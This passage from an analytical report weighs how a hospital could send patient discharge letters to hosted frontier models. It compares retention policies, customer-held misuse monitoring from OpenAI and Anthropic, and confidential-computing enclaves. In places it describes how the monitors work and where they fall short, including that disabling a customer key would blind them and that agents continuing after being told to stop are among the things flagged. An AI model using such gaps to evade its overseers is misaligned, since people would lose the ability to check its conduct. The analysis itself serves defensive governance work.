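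According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, Anthropic's general policy also lets it keep content it flags for up to two years, rather than a month. If Anthropic's classifiers flagged clinical detail by mistake, the company might keep some of the hospital's most sensitive letters longest. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published its exact criteria for deciding that use is unsafe.

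Courts can also demand stored text. In The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, a court ordered the company to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. OpenAI said the order did not affect ZDR customers because it had never stored their data. Forrester raised the possibility of government access, noting that the 30-day period matched one in a White House executive order. But that order concerned early government access to models, so the match is weak evidence that officials would see customers' prompts.

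Custodians also have to consider how reliably a provider runs its own controls. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* covers a classifier failure disclosed in Anthropic's August risk report. The report also disclosed that contractors at outside companies had obtained a key to Mythos Preview, an earlier restricted model, which gave them access for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it and said that no customer data was exposed. Neither incident leaked stored prompts, but the classifier failure still matters to a hospital that relies on access logs, because a single setting disabled both a safeguard and the log that would have revealed the problem.

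Anthropic responds that it limits both access to the records and their use. It has promised to use them only for safety and not to train new Claude models on them, and it described its privacy controls in a technical white paper. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, eligible organisations can also add customer-managed keys and receive logs of access to their data. These measures reduce the risk that an employee reads patient letters out of curiosity, but they do not help a custodian whose rules prohibit the transfer itself, such as the All of Us Research Program.

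Anthropic also points out that customers with ZDR can keep it when they use earlier models. But by December, any Claude model released before June will be at least six months old. Raschka estimates that the best open-weight model trails the frontier by less than six months, so a hospital with enough computing power might get better results from a local model than from an older hosted one.

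## The case for monitoring records that the customer holds

A detector that looks for misuse over several weeks needs the prompts and responses from those weeks, but the provider does not have to store them. In August and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a system that can leave the records with the customer while the provider's software checks them for misuse. The provider's staff do not normally read the text. A hospital could then use a current frontier model without storing a month of patients' letters with an AI company.

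Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, compared OpenAI and Anthropic in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade report. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule was then in force. Gogia thought Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert. Eight days after the report, Anthropic announced its own customer-held system.

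In both systems, the hospital still sends each letter to a model hosted outside its secure data environment and keeps control of only the monitoring record. A custodian that forbids sending records to any outside system, as the All of Us Research Program does, could not use either.

### Private Safety Processing

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduced Private Safety Processing on August 19 to supplement zero data retention (ZDR). Classifiers already checked each exchange separately for customers with ZDR. The new system also examines related exchanges together, which requires a record of them.

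The hospital first sets up storage that it controls. When a researcher sends a prompt, the model answers and the usual classifiers check the exchange. OpenAI does not retain the text, but an encrypted record stays in the hospital's storage. OpenAI's software analyses related records for patterns such as repeated attempts to get past a safeguard, or a threat disguised as routine research. It also looks for AI agents that have gone wrong, such as one that continues after its user has told it to stop.

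If the software identifies a risk, the hospital receives the full alert. OpenAI receives a safety signal with a category and a severity, which it uses to decide whether to act against the hospital. OpenAI's staff cannot see the text, even when the software has flagged it. The hospital can look up the exchange in its own records, and it can appeal an alert it thinks is wrong by sharing information with OpenAI.

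If the hospital appealed, a description of the study might be enough to explain why its prompts mention so many overdoses. But if OpenAI wanted to see the letter that set off the alert, the hospital might have no right to show it, and would then have to accept the penalty or breach a patient's confidence. OpenAI did not specify in its announcement what evidence it would accept.

The penalty could fall on one researcher or on the whole hospital. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, which covers its GPT-5 models, describes a "safety identifier", a code that identifies which of a customer's users sent a request. After a high-confidence violation, OpenAI blocks that identifier from its models and currently cannot unblock it. After repeated violations, the whole organisation can lose access. If OpenAI handles alerts from Private Safety Processing in the same way, the hospital should give each researcher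 a separate identifier, so that one false alarm does not stop everyone's work. Even a successful appeal might not restore the blocked identifier.

OpenAI still keeps some information under ZDR. It classes account details, usage statistics and the profiles of people who use its service directly as "system data", which it may store outside the region a customer has chosen. System data also includes the schema, which describes the format the model's answer must follow. For the discharge letters, the schema would be the column headings of the team's table, which are harmless as long as nobody puts a patient's details in them. OpenAI may also keep encrypted intermediate calculations on its processors for up to 24 hours to save work on repeated prompts. PhysioNet had warned researchers about this kind of caching in services that advertise ZDR.

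OpenAI was testing the system with early customers in August and planned to start a wider rollout in September. By late November, OpenAI's documentation listed ZDR with Private Safety Processing among its data controls and referred customers to a setup guide and a technical white paper. Neither the announcement nor the data-controls page specifies how long a customer must keep the records or explains how the software identifies related exchanges.

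### When OpenAI stores the records itself

OpenAI said in its August announcement that it was also developing a version for customers who use its storage. This version would encrypt their text with customer-managed keys, and OpenAI's staff would have no copy of them. OpenAI's documentation now lists Private Retention, the encrypted storage that it can impose on a customer, by its full name, Private Retention with Private Safety Processing (formerly "Eyes Off").

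Private Retention shares a name with the ZDR version, which could mislead a custodian, because under Private Retention the provider does store patients' text. OpenAI may keep the content its classifiers flag and a sample of other requests, so a letter could be logged without being flagged.

OpenAI's data-controls page does not specify who holds the keys to decrypt these logs, and leaves further detail to an appendix of the white paper. If the hospital had the only keys, OpenAI could not carry out a legally required review without the hospital's help. The hospital should therefore get the key arrangement in writing before it accepts Private Retention.

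OpenAI has dealt with one legal obstacle for American hospitals. A customer with a signed healthcare agreement may process patient information through the eligible services once OpenAI has set up Private Retention for it, even if OpenAI retains the information. A British hospital may have a new problem, because OpenAI offers storage in its European region to customers on Private Retention but lists only ZDR and Modified Abuse Monitoring as qualifying for its UK region. If OpenAI moved the hospital to Private Retention, the hospital might lose the right to UK storage at the same time as OpenAI began to store its letters.

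### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on September 1, after working on the design with more than 100 customers, including every American bank that regulators consider systemically important. Healthcare companies took part, but most of the customers Anthropic named were banks, payment companies and technology firms. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* cautioned that the feedback came from a self-selected group of large buyers. Large banks already employ security teams to watch for misconduct by their own staff, and few research environments can match those teams.

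EFS has three parts, and customers choose which to turn on:

- Customer-owned storage. The records go to the customer's own account with Amazon, Google or Microsoft, under its own access rules and audit logs.
- Customer-managed keys. Anthropic encrypts the data with a key that the customer holds in its cloud account.
- Fully automated review. Anthropic's employees do not review the records, and the customer's staff handle whatever the software finds.

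A hospital that uses EFS may still have its records in Anthropic's storage or allow Anthropic's staff to review them. It would need to turn on both customer-owned storage and fully automated review to keep patients' text out of Anthropic's storage and away from its staff.

With all three parts on, the process starts much like OpenAI's. A researcher sends a prompt, Claude answers, and what Anthropic's *API and data retention* calls "Sealed Safety Data" goes to the hospital's storage. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of this traffic, in which new exchanges replace the oldest ones. It checks for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, and for signs that someone has stolen the customer's login details. Anthropic has not announced the length of the window. According to The Stack, customers store the data under their own retention policies.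 Anthropic presumably sets a minimum retention period, because a customer that deleted its records every night would undermine the monitoring.

The two designs differ most in what happens after an alert. OpenAI receives a category and a severity for each one. Anthropic says its flags go "directly to the customer and their people take it from there". It does not say whether it receives a copy, or what it would do if a customer ignored a serious flag. Sending flags to the customer makes sense when a thief has taken over the account, because the customer is a victim who wants to stop the attack. It does not protect against misuse directed by the customer's own management. Anthropic reduces that risk by checking which organisations are eligible.

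EFS had reached public beta by November 24 (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*; Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*). Customers still had to apply, and Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* said that applying did not guarantee access. In early December, Anthropic's documentation listed EFS as one of three current data arrangements and called its older form of ZDR "Legacy ZDR". Anthropic's temporary ZDR for the Fable models was to last only until EFS was ready, so a hospital that relies on it should expect to set up its own storage.

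Anthropic also requires Amazon Bedrock customers to have EFS before they can join its programme that lifts some cybersecurity restrictions for approved users. OpenAI has a similar requirement for customers who want its GPT-6 Cyber model with ZDR.

### What the customer's key controls

Anthropic's software can read data protected by a customer-managed key, since Anthropic uses the key to encrypt and decrypt it. The customer can stop this by disabling the key. According to Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys*, Anthropic then loses the ability to decrypt the data within about an hour. If the customer deletes the key, nobody at Anthropic can recover the data.

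The customer can also check how often Anthropic uses the key. Anthropic's *What are customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK)?* states that the customer's cloud audit logs will record every operation. A hospital, for example, could notice that Anthropic had decrypted far more records than usual. The logs would not show what Anthropic's software did with the decrypted text.

A hospital should set up the key before it sends the first letter, because the key protects only data written after it takes effect. A customer cannot remove or replace a key once it has attached it. An administrator who wanted to hide misuse could disable the key so that the software could no longer access the records, although Anthropic would probably notice that its monitoring had stopped working.

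### Custody and control compared

The table assumes that an Anthropic customer has turned on all three parts of EFS.

| | OpenAI, ZDR with Private Safety Processing | OpenAI, Private Retention | Anthropic, EFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the records | Customer | OpenAI | Customer |
| Who holds the keys | Customer controls the encrypted storage | Customer, in the August plan; current data-controls page does not specify | Customer, but Anthropic's software can use them |
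| Who runs detection | OpenAI's software | OpenAI's software | Anthropic's software |
| Who sees an alert | Customer in full; OpenAI sees category and severity | Customer in full and OpenAI in part, in the August plan | Customer; Anthropic does not specify what it sees |
| Who reviews the text | Customer's staff; OpenAI's staff only if the customer shares it | OpenAI's staff only if the law requires it | Customer's staff |
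| Who can cut off access | OpenAI; customer, for its own users | OpenAI; customer, for its own users | Anthropic, as host of the model; customer, for its own users |

In every column, the provider runs both the model and the detection software. Wells Fargo, one of the banks that advised Anthropic, approved of this division: "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection." Under the arrangements either company has announced, the customer therefore cannot adjust the detector to its own work. A hospital, for example, has to trust that the provider's software can tell a clinical account of poisoning from a dangerous request.

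### Where the software reads the records

Software generally has to decrypt a text before it can assess its meaning. It could do this on the provider's servers, in the customer's cloud account or in a hardware-protected enclave. Neither company says in its announcement where this happens. OpenAI promises that its "personnel" cannot access the content, which would still allow its software to read the text on OpenAI's machines.

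In its notes on cost, Anthropic warns customers who use their own storage that their cloud company will bill them for reads, writes and "egress", meaning the movement of data out of that storage. This suggests that at least some records are sent to Anthropic's software, instead of the software running where the records are stored. The evidence is weak, because a customer can also incur egress charges by downloading its own files.

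Where the monitoring software decrypts records matters less for a hosted model than for one inside the secure data environment, because a hosted model already has to process the letter in readable form on outside machines. But the model needs a letter only while it answers, whereas monitoring software may return to it repeatedly for as long as the letter stays in the window. If the software decrypts records on the provider's servers, a fault or break-in there could expose every letter in the window at once, even though the hospital stores them itself.

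Gogia thought the design was feasible, because security teams have long worked with indirect indicators. He thought the difficulty was verifying it. A hospital can inspect its own storage and count uses of its key, but it has to trust the provider about what happens in between.

Both companies want to catch misuse spread over several accounts. When each customer holds its own records, the provider needs software that can read several customers' stores together, or it must compare only the signals. Neither company explains in its announcement whether its system does either.

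### Exceptions to the promises

Both companies make exceptions that a custodian would need to include in its data protection assessment. Under both versions of Private Safety Processing, OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for human review, because the law requires it to report apparent cases. Typed discharge letters should not trigger this review, but if a hospital sent clinical photographs of injured children, an OpenAI reviewer might see one. OpenAI can also move a customer from ZDR to Safety Retention, which allows human review.

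Anthropic's rule that it may keep flagged content for up to two years applies "even with ZDR or HIPAA arrangements in place". (HIPAA is the main American medical privacy law.) This seems to conflict with the promise that EFS sends flags to the customer and leaves the data in the customer's storage. Anthropic may have written the exception with its older arrangements in mind, but it appears under the heading "Retention regardless of arrangement". A hospital should ask for a contract term that resolves the conflict.

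There may be other exceptions. One of the groups that advised Anthropic says its members helped define, among other things, the conditions under which a human may look at the data. Anthropic's announcement does not set out those conditions.

EFS also does not cover some features. If a programmer lets Claude run code on Anthropic's servers, for instance, Anthropic may keep the data involved for up to 30 days. Anthropic warns customers not to rely on its system to block such features under EFS, but for organisations that have signed up to its HIPAA arrangement, it rejects most requests that use features the arrangement does not cover. A hospital using EFS would have to disable the features EFS does not cover and check that nobody had turned them back on.

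### The discharge letters under each design

With either design, the hospital still needs an exception to its rules or a wider boundary for its secure data environment before it can send the 40,000 letters to a hosted model.

The hospital then has to decide where to put the monitoring records. A storage account inside the environment's boundary would be covered by the existing access rules and logs, but the provider's software must be able to reach it, and many secure data environments deliberately block outside connections. Storing the records outside the boundary would create a second collection of patients' letters under weaker controls. The hospital should also ask Anthropic whether hospital staff can open the Sealed Safety Data, since they need to see a flagged exchange to judge it.

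Storage itself would be cheap. The letters and the model's answers would probably take up less than a gigabyte as plain text, and Anthropic does not charge for EFS.

The team would lose some convenient features. Under EFS, it could not submit new jobs to Anthropic's batch service and would have to send the letters individually, as it would with OpenAI under ZDR. Anthropic also has a feature that forces the model's answers into a fixed format, which would suit a table, but a customer-managed key turns it off for Fable and Anthropic's other most capable models. The team would have to either ask for the format in the prompt and write a program to find answers that do not fit, or do without the key and rely on the storage account's ordinary encryption.

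Suppose the software flags a letter about a patient who swallowed pesticide. Under Private Safety Processing, an authorised member of the hospital's staff opens the full alert and sees at once that the letter is clinical. OpenAI sees only a category, perhaps chemical weapons, and a severity. One such signal may not matter, but 40,000 letters could include hundreds about poisonings, and the signals together might look to OpenAI like a sustained attempt to get dangerous information. It would therefore help if the hospital explained the study to OpenAI before it starts. Under EFS, the flag goes to the hospital, which can clear it without an appeal, unless Anthropic also acts on flags in some way it has not described.

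Both designs combine the provider's knowledge of attacks with the hospital's knowledge of its researchers. If a member of the team asks for help breaking into a supplier's network and the request triggers an alert, the hospital can question that researcher the same day and suspend only that person.

However, someone at the hospital has to do this work. Gogia observed that ZDR moves the burden of investigation to the customer, and that Private Safety Processing does not supply the detailed records an investigator would need. A thief may well use stolen login details at night, when a large bank has security staff on duty. Staff at a research environment that opens on weekdays may not read the flag until morning. Under OpenAI's design, the company has at least received a signal and may act on it in the meantime.

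An American hospital also has to check that its business associate agreement covers each feature it uses, because a feature can qualify for ZDR without qualifying for the agreement, as Anthropic's tool for fetching web pages does. Anthropic advises organisations that handle patient information to use its HIPAA arrangement, under which Anthropic can retain data with extra safeguards. This arrangement may satisfy American law, but it would not satisfy a custodian who wants no copy of the letters outside its control.

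With the right settings, both designs could meet PhysioNet's conditions on retention, training and human review. PhysioNet also advises researchers to avoid services they cannot fully verify, which is harder to follow because they cannot currently verify where either company's software decrypts the records.

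## Enclaves that shield data from the provider and weights from the customer

With confidential computing, a hospital would not have to rely entirely on the provider's word about what happens to its letters. The model runs in an enclave that the operator cannot access, and the hospital can check which software is running before it sends anything.

Enclaves could also protect the provider's weights. A company that installs a closed model on a hospital's computers risks having the weights copied, and an enclave could keep them unreadable there. In principle, one machine could hide the hospital's letters from the provider and the weights from the hospital. The large systems now in service aim only to hide the user's data.

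### From sealed memory to deletion

An enclave, also called a trusted execution environment (TEE), depends on isolated memory. The processor encrypts everything the enclave writes to memory with a key that stays inside the chip, so an administrator who copies the memory gets only scrambled data. Early enclaves had little memory and needed specially written software, according to *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* by MIRI, a research institute that studies the risks of advanced AI. Newer enclaves can hold a whole virtual machine, which behaves like an ordinary computer. Google, Microsoft and Tencent rent them out.

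Isolation is of little use if the enclave's own software copies the letters elsewhere. The hardware therefore computes a short fingerprint of the software as it starts, which changes if anyone alters the code. The chip signs a report, called an attestation, that contains the fingerprint. The hospital's computer checks the signature, compares the fingerprint with the one published for the software it expects, and refuses to connect if they differ.

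A dishonest operator could still show the hospital one machine's report and send the letters to another. *OpenPcc* (2026) presents an open-source design for running language models in enclaves. The design prevents this switch by tying the report to an encryption key. The enclave creates a pair of keys when it starts, and the private key never leaves it. The signed report binds the public key to that enclave. The hospital encrypts its letter with the public key, and only the enclave holding the private key can decrypt it.

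The enclave may also need encrypted files from outside, such as the model's weights, and a separate key service holds the key to them. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, describes how the enclave gets that key. The enclave sends the service its attestation and a temporary public key. The service checks the attestation and returns the file key, encrypted so that only this enclave can open it. If someone changes the enclave's code, the code's fingerprint changes too, and the enclave gets no key until whoever runs the service approves the new version.

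Large models run mostly on a separate AI chip, usually a graphics processor (GPU), so data has to travel between the main processor and the GPU. NVIDIA's H100 has a confidential mode that encrypts this connection and blocks outside access to the GPU's memory. An operator can also attach a GPU without such a mode, but the connection is then unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this approach is not fully secure.

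Once the model has answered, the software should erase the letter. The *OpenPcc* prototype wipes the prompt, the keys for that request and the model's cache of intermediate calculations before the response leaves the machine. Erasing the cache matters because researchers have reconstructed prompts from this kind of data. The software carries out the deletion, so the hospital can rely on it only if somebody the hospital trusts has read the code behind the fingerprint.

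### Protecting the letters and protecting the weights

Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish three parties: the owner of the data, the owner of the model and the company that runs the machines. They assume none of the three trusts the others. Data and weights reach the enclave by different routes, so protecting each requires its own design, and a system may protect only one of them.

To protect its letters, the hospital has to keep them encrypted until they are inside the enclave. Some services could instead decrypt the letters when they reach the cloud company, then pass them to the enclave. The model's owner still couldn't read them, but the cloud company could, so a hospital should ask where a service decrypts its letters.

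The provider protects the weights by encrypting them before they leave its own systems. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes an encrypted package that cannot be used until it reaches an enclave that has passed attestation. Red Hat, which sells software for running such systems, argues that attestation for a closed model has to be mutual. The provider needs to check the enclave before its weights go in, and the hospital needs to do the same before sending its letters.

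A secure data environment could protect both the data and the weights by running a provider's closed model in an enclave on the environment's own machines. The letters would stay where they are, and hospital staff could use the model without being able to copy it. The provider would keep some control because it could refuse to release the key the next time the enclave started. For particularly risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when an enclave needs the key. If the provider hosted the service, the environment would have to allow a brief connection at start-up. The provider would then learn that the model was running, but not what anyone asked it.

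Neither side should accept software that only the other has seen. If the provider alone builds the enclave's software, the hospital cannot rule out a hidden function that copies its letters, and the provider has the same worry about its weights if the hospital builds it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want all parties to be able to audit the source code. They also describe reproducible builds, in which anyone who compiles the same source code gets an identical program, so the hospital and the provider could each compute the correct fingerprint.

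Pattern Labs and Anthropic set out design principles, not a product. They do not describe any checks for misuse.

### Systems in service

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. It originally ran only on Apple's chips in Apple's data centres. *OpenPcc* objects that the company running the service also vouched for the hardware.

In 2026, Apple extended the system to Google's cloud, where it uses Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and a Google security chip. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, software attestation for any component that could leak user data if compromised must rely on at least two independent vendors. This requirement partly answers the objection, although Apple still approves all the software. Apple planned to phase in the full protections during a summer preview.

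Apple promised to publish every program that runs on these machines and to let outside researchers test live machines. When *OpenPcc* compared the designs, Apple had released only part of its source code and build process, so outsiders could inspect the programs in use but could not rebuild them from source.

Google's Private AI Compute lets phones use Gemini models that run on Google's own AI chips (TPUs). Google hired the security consultancy NCC Group to review it. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* that the system gives users strong protection against a rogue employee, but that Google as a whole could still expose their data. They thought this was unavoidable, because whoever designs the hardware can always build in a way to extract data.

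Google publishes fingerprints of its programs, but at the time of the outside review, only auditors whom Google had given access to its internal systems could verify them. Google called the review a foundation and promised deeper independent checks later.

Meta built Private Processing so that WhatsApp users could have AI summarise their messages without Meta being able to read them. As Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) explains, the phone compares the enclave's attestation with an outside company's log of approved software. The phone sends its request through another company's relay, which hides the user's internet address.

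NCC Group reviewed this system too. Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues (2025) found in *Security and Privacy Assessment* that users still have to trust Meta not to hide anything in its unpublished software, to guard its signing keys, and not to collude with Cloudflare or Fastly, which run the log and the relay.

Users reach these three systems from their own phones or computers and have no physical access to the machine that holds the weights, so the companies have little need to hide the weights from them and do not list this among their aims. *OpenPcc* also protects only the user's text. The table compares the four systems with Anthropic's published principles.

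| | Apple, Private Cloud Compute | Google, Private AI Compute | Meta, Private Processing | OpenPcc | Anthropic, confidential inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In service; Google Cloud version began as a preview | In service | In service | Research prototype | Design principles |
| Whom the user must trust | Apple; also Intel, NVIDIA and Google in the Google Cloud version | Google and AMD | Meta, AMD and NVIDIA; Cloudflare and Fastly not to collude with Meta | Intel and NVIDIA | Chip makers, the company running the machines and whoever audits the code |
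| What outsiders can inspect | Programs and part of the source code | Fingerprints; more for auditors Google admits | Programs and some source code, as promised in 2025 | All source code, with reproducible builds | Source code, if the parties publish it |
| Misuse checks inside | None in the 2026 announcement | Software that checks answers | A model that checks summaries | None | None described |
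| What leaves the enclave | Answer | Answer and redacted logs | Answer and limited reliability logs | Encrypted answer | Answer |
| Protects weights | Not a stated aim | Not a stated aim | Not a stated aim | No | Yes, as an option |

*OpenPcc* is inconsistent about Google. Its text criticises the company for vouching for its own hardware, but its summary table gives Google full marks for separating the two roles. The roles are partly separated, because the enclaves that handle requests rely on AMD's technology while the model runs on Google's chips.

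A hospital research team would need a service for organisations. On November 25, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had begun testing one, called Private Inference, with a small group of customers. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the service processes prompts in enclaves that customers can verify, and that OpenAI is adding capacity but has given no date for general release. *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, says that OpenAI had not announced a price either.

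The Canadian company Cohere has added enclaves to Model Vault, which gives each customer a separate installation. Cohere claims that neither it nor the cloud company can see the data (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*). It plans to publish the software that runs the model, so that auditors can confirm that the software does not log or leak anything. According to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*, an Intel service, rather than Cohere, checks the attestation.

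### Misuse checks inside the enclave

Google and Meta both show that a provider can run safety checks without letting its staff read the text. In Google's system, separate safety software, which also runs in enclaves, checks that each answer follows Google's policies and contains no copyrighted material. Meta uses a second language model, called Output Guard, to decide whether a summary meets its standards.

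These checks apply to the model's output. They could stop an answer that breaks the rules, but neither review describes a check that tracks a user over several weeks. Google designed its system to make such tracking impossible. According to Anderson and colleagues, even Google cannot tell whether two requests come from the same person. Google can still limit the number of requests by issuing tokens that it cannot later trace to the phone that received them.

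Anonymity makes sense for someone summarising private messages, but it would defeat the monitoring that Anthropic and OpenAI want for their most capable models, because that monitoring depends on linking requests. A provider can withhold an answer from an anonymous user, but it does not know whose account to suspend. The hospital's researchers have already given their names to the custodian, so a service for them could keep the encryption without the anonymity.

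An enclave that erases each request also cannot compare it with later ones, so monitoring over time needs a record kept elsewhere. OpenAI offers Private Inference alongside Private Safety Processing, whose records can stay in storage that the customer controls. Neither Faisal nor 凤凰网 specifies whether the software that examines those records also runs in an enclave. If it does, and OpenAI lets customers check that enclave's attestation, a hospital could confirm which software decrypts its letters during monitoring.

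Research designs often don't address misuse. *OpenPcc* treats jailbreaking as outside its scope because its purpose is to stop the operator from spying on the user. A custodian that adopted OpenPcc would have to add its own safeguards against misuse, as it would for any other local model.

### What the protection costs in speed

Confidential computing seems to slow a small model only slightly. *OpenPcc* reports tests of Meta's Llama-3 8B on one server with an Intel processor and a single H100. The tests compared the protected service with an otherwise similar unprotected one, using 16 combinations of prompt length and number of simultaneous requests. Protection increased the wait for the first word of the answer by a median of 6.73%. The increase was largest, at 28.9%, for a single very short prompt, and fell below 1% at the heaviest loads. After the first word, the protected model produced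 text a median of 3.78% more slowly.

Attestation took about two seconds, but the hospital's computer could reuse the result for five minutes. Processing 40,000 letters one at a time, with answers of about 100 words, would take about 16 hours at the measured speed. Repeated attestation would add about seven minutes.

Those percentages leave out some slowdowns. Both versions sent requests through a gateway, which by itself cut each request's speed from 63 to 26 tokens (word fragments) a second at the heaviest load. The user's computer, the gateway and the model were all virtual machines on the same server, so the tests did not include real network delays.

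The results may also not hold for a frontier model, which runs on many chips at once. The connections between those chips would need protection too, and the guidance from Pattern Labs and Anthropic does not cover them. Bakos Lang and colleagues accepted the connections in Meta's system partly because each model ran on a single GPU, and they warned that a version with several GPUs could be less secure.

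In theory, cryptography could remove the need to trust any hardware by letting a computer work on text without decrypting it, but this is far too slow today. According to *OpenPcc*, one such system produced about 0.2 tokens a second. At that rate, the hospital's job would take nearly ten months. Cryptographic proofs of which model produced an answer are also slow, and MIRI says they slow the model down by several orders of magnitude.

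### What independent reviewers found

Ten NCC Group consultants spent 100 working days between them on Google's system and its public report. Anderson and colleagues listed 11 findings and rated none above medium risk. Two of the three medium findings could have made the service unavailable, and the third concerned working out who had sent a request. Google said it was addressing all of them.

However, the review did not cover AMD's enclave technology, and the consultants had to rely on Google for some of the evidence. For example, they checked whether a crash would leak user data by watching on a shared screen while Google crashed its own programs. They also could not confirm Google's statement that only three of its programs handle users' raw data.

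Two firms reviewed Meta's system before its launch. Bakos Lang and colleagues reported 21 findings and considered 16 of them fixed by the end of their review, including the three they thought most important. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues, eight of them high-severity, from a 12-week review.

Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that the most serious issues could have let an attacker bypass the privacy protections. In some cases the attestation would still have looked valid, because the measurement didn't cover part of the system's configuration. Meta fully resolved 16 of the issues before launch and partly resolved four. It left the remaining eight, all minor, unresolved and gave its reasons for each.

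The two firms emphasised mostly different problems, so one audit had not been enough to find everything important, even in a system whose developer had invested heavily in security. The shorter list of problems at Google is weak evidence that its system is safer, because the reviews covered different components.

*How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes break-ins at two smaller companies. At Phala, a server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the enclave's protection, and the attacker also breached a monitoring dashboard outside the enclave. At NEAR AI, the enclave worked properly, but an attacker exploited flaws in the company's software, including a program that ran inside the enclave.

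Miller, who reviews such services as a volunteer, knows of only one professional audit of the software behind them, though volunteers have looked at much of it. One group had noted an unprotected control at NEAR AI months before the attack, but missed the two flaws that let the attacker use it. Four volunteer reviews, including Miller's own, missed a different weakness at another company, Venice. Publishing the code makes such flaws easier to find, but people with enough time and skill still have to look for them.

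### What attestation leaves open

Attestation identifies the code that is running, but that code can match its fingerprint perfectly and still have a bug that leaks letters, as the NEAR AI case shows. The hospital would need to rely on auditors who have read the software and can confirm that the fingerprint belongs to the version they read. Trail of Bits found that Meta had made progress on reproducible builds but that full reproducibility remained difficult.

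The hospital also has to trust the chip makers. If someone stole a manufacturer's signing key or found a flaw in its chips, a fake enclave might pass for a real one. Bakos Lang and colleagues point out that the AMD and NVIDIA technologies in Meta's system are fairly new and have "imperfect track records", and that NVIDIA has documented its technology less thoroughly than AMD. Apple's use of two independent vendors reduces this risk because an attacker would have to defeat both.

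Physical attacks have weakened some of the enclaves' guarantees. Researchers have published successful attacks of this kind on AMD and Intel enclaves, and Trail of Bits notes that AMD does not claim full protection against advanced ones. Meta had to add controls over which processors its system would trust. Cohere's *Security Model* also lists attacks that need deep physical access among the risks Cohere has not fully eliminated.

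Bakos Lang and colleagues considered physical attacks on Meta's machines improbable because an attacker would need special tools, expert knowledge and time alone with the hardware. That judgement depends on where the machine is. Guards and cameras keep most people away from the machines in Meta's data centres. But if a provider installed its model at a hospital and wanted to keep the weights secret from the hospital, the hospital would own the machine that held them, and the provider could reasonably doubt that an enclave is enough.

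Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a report in which the research organisation RAND strongly recommends confidential computing, with protection against physical attack, for models whose theft would be especially dangerous. Anthropic might therefore be willing to install an older or less capable model at a hospital long before it would install its best one.

According to Cohere, an observer may still see when requests to an enclave arrive, how large they are and which model they use. For the hospital team, this would reveal that somebody is processing thousands of documents, but not what they contain. The company that runs the machine can also switch it off at any time, so an enclave does not guarantee that the service will stay available.

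### The defenders' case

Sai Deep Tetali, who leads the team that builds OpenAI's privacy infrastructure, argued in *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk for the computing association USENIX, that providers don't have to choose between privacy and safety. Tetali said that encryption, enclaves and attestation can support strong safeguards without routine human access, although people often assume that a provider must see a great deal of user data to prevent misuse. Tetali added that, unlike a written policy, these technologies offer guarantees that outsiders can audit.

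The argument is plausible for a custodian whose rules forbid human review. Such a custodian might accept automated monitoring if it could verify that only a category and a severity leave the enclave. Privacy would then help monitoring, because without it the custodian would use a local model and the provider could not monitor the text at all.

Tetali works for a company that sells such a system, and the abstract of the talk gives no figures on how much misuse the system catches. The abstract lists problems that OpenAI has not yet settled, including trust boundaries, appeals, incidents and software updates. An incident would be hard to investigate if the provider's engineers could not read the text that caused it.

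Defenders can also point out that most of the known failures came from mistakes in building or running the systems. Trail of Bits reached this conclusion about Meta's issues and thought that enclaves could support private AI features if developers were rigorous, but it expected other companies to repeat the mistakes. A hospital would be safer with a service that has had several outside audits than with a new one on the same hardware.

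The fairest comparison is with ordinary hosting, where one employee with the right access might be able to read a letter. According to Anderson and colleagues, no single insider should be able to do this in Google's system. Apple and Meta also try to prevent an attacker from steering a chosen person's requests to a compromised machine, so that a break-in would expose only the requests that happened to reach that machine. This protection would help the hospital less than it helps a phone user, because the team would send all 40,000 letters to the same service, and even a random sample would expose many patients.

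Custodians would probably differ in how they respond to a hosted enclave. PhysioNet asks researchers to verify a service's practices, and attestation would help them do so. An enclave in a provider's data centre would still break the All of Us Research Program's ban on outside systems. An enclave inside the programme's own environment might not, but the provider would then have to trust the hardware to protect its weights.

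## Whether the Five Safes can govern misuse of a model

Wherever the model runs, the hospital has to decide who may use it, for what purpose and under what supervision. Custodians already make such decisions with the Five Safes, but those five questions are meant to protect the people in the data, and misuse of a model can harm others. If someone on the hospital team uses the model to break into a supplier's network, the victim is a company that may not appear in any of the 40,000 discharge letters.

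### A framework about disclosure

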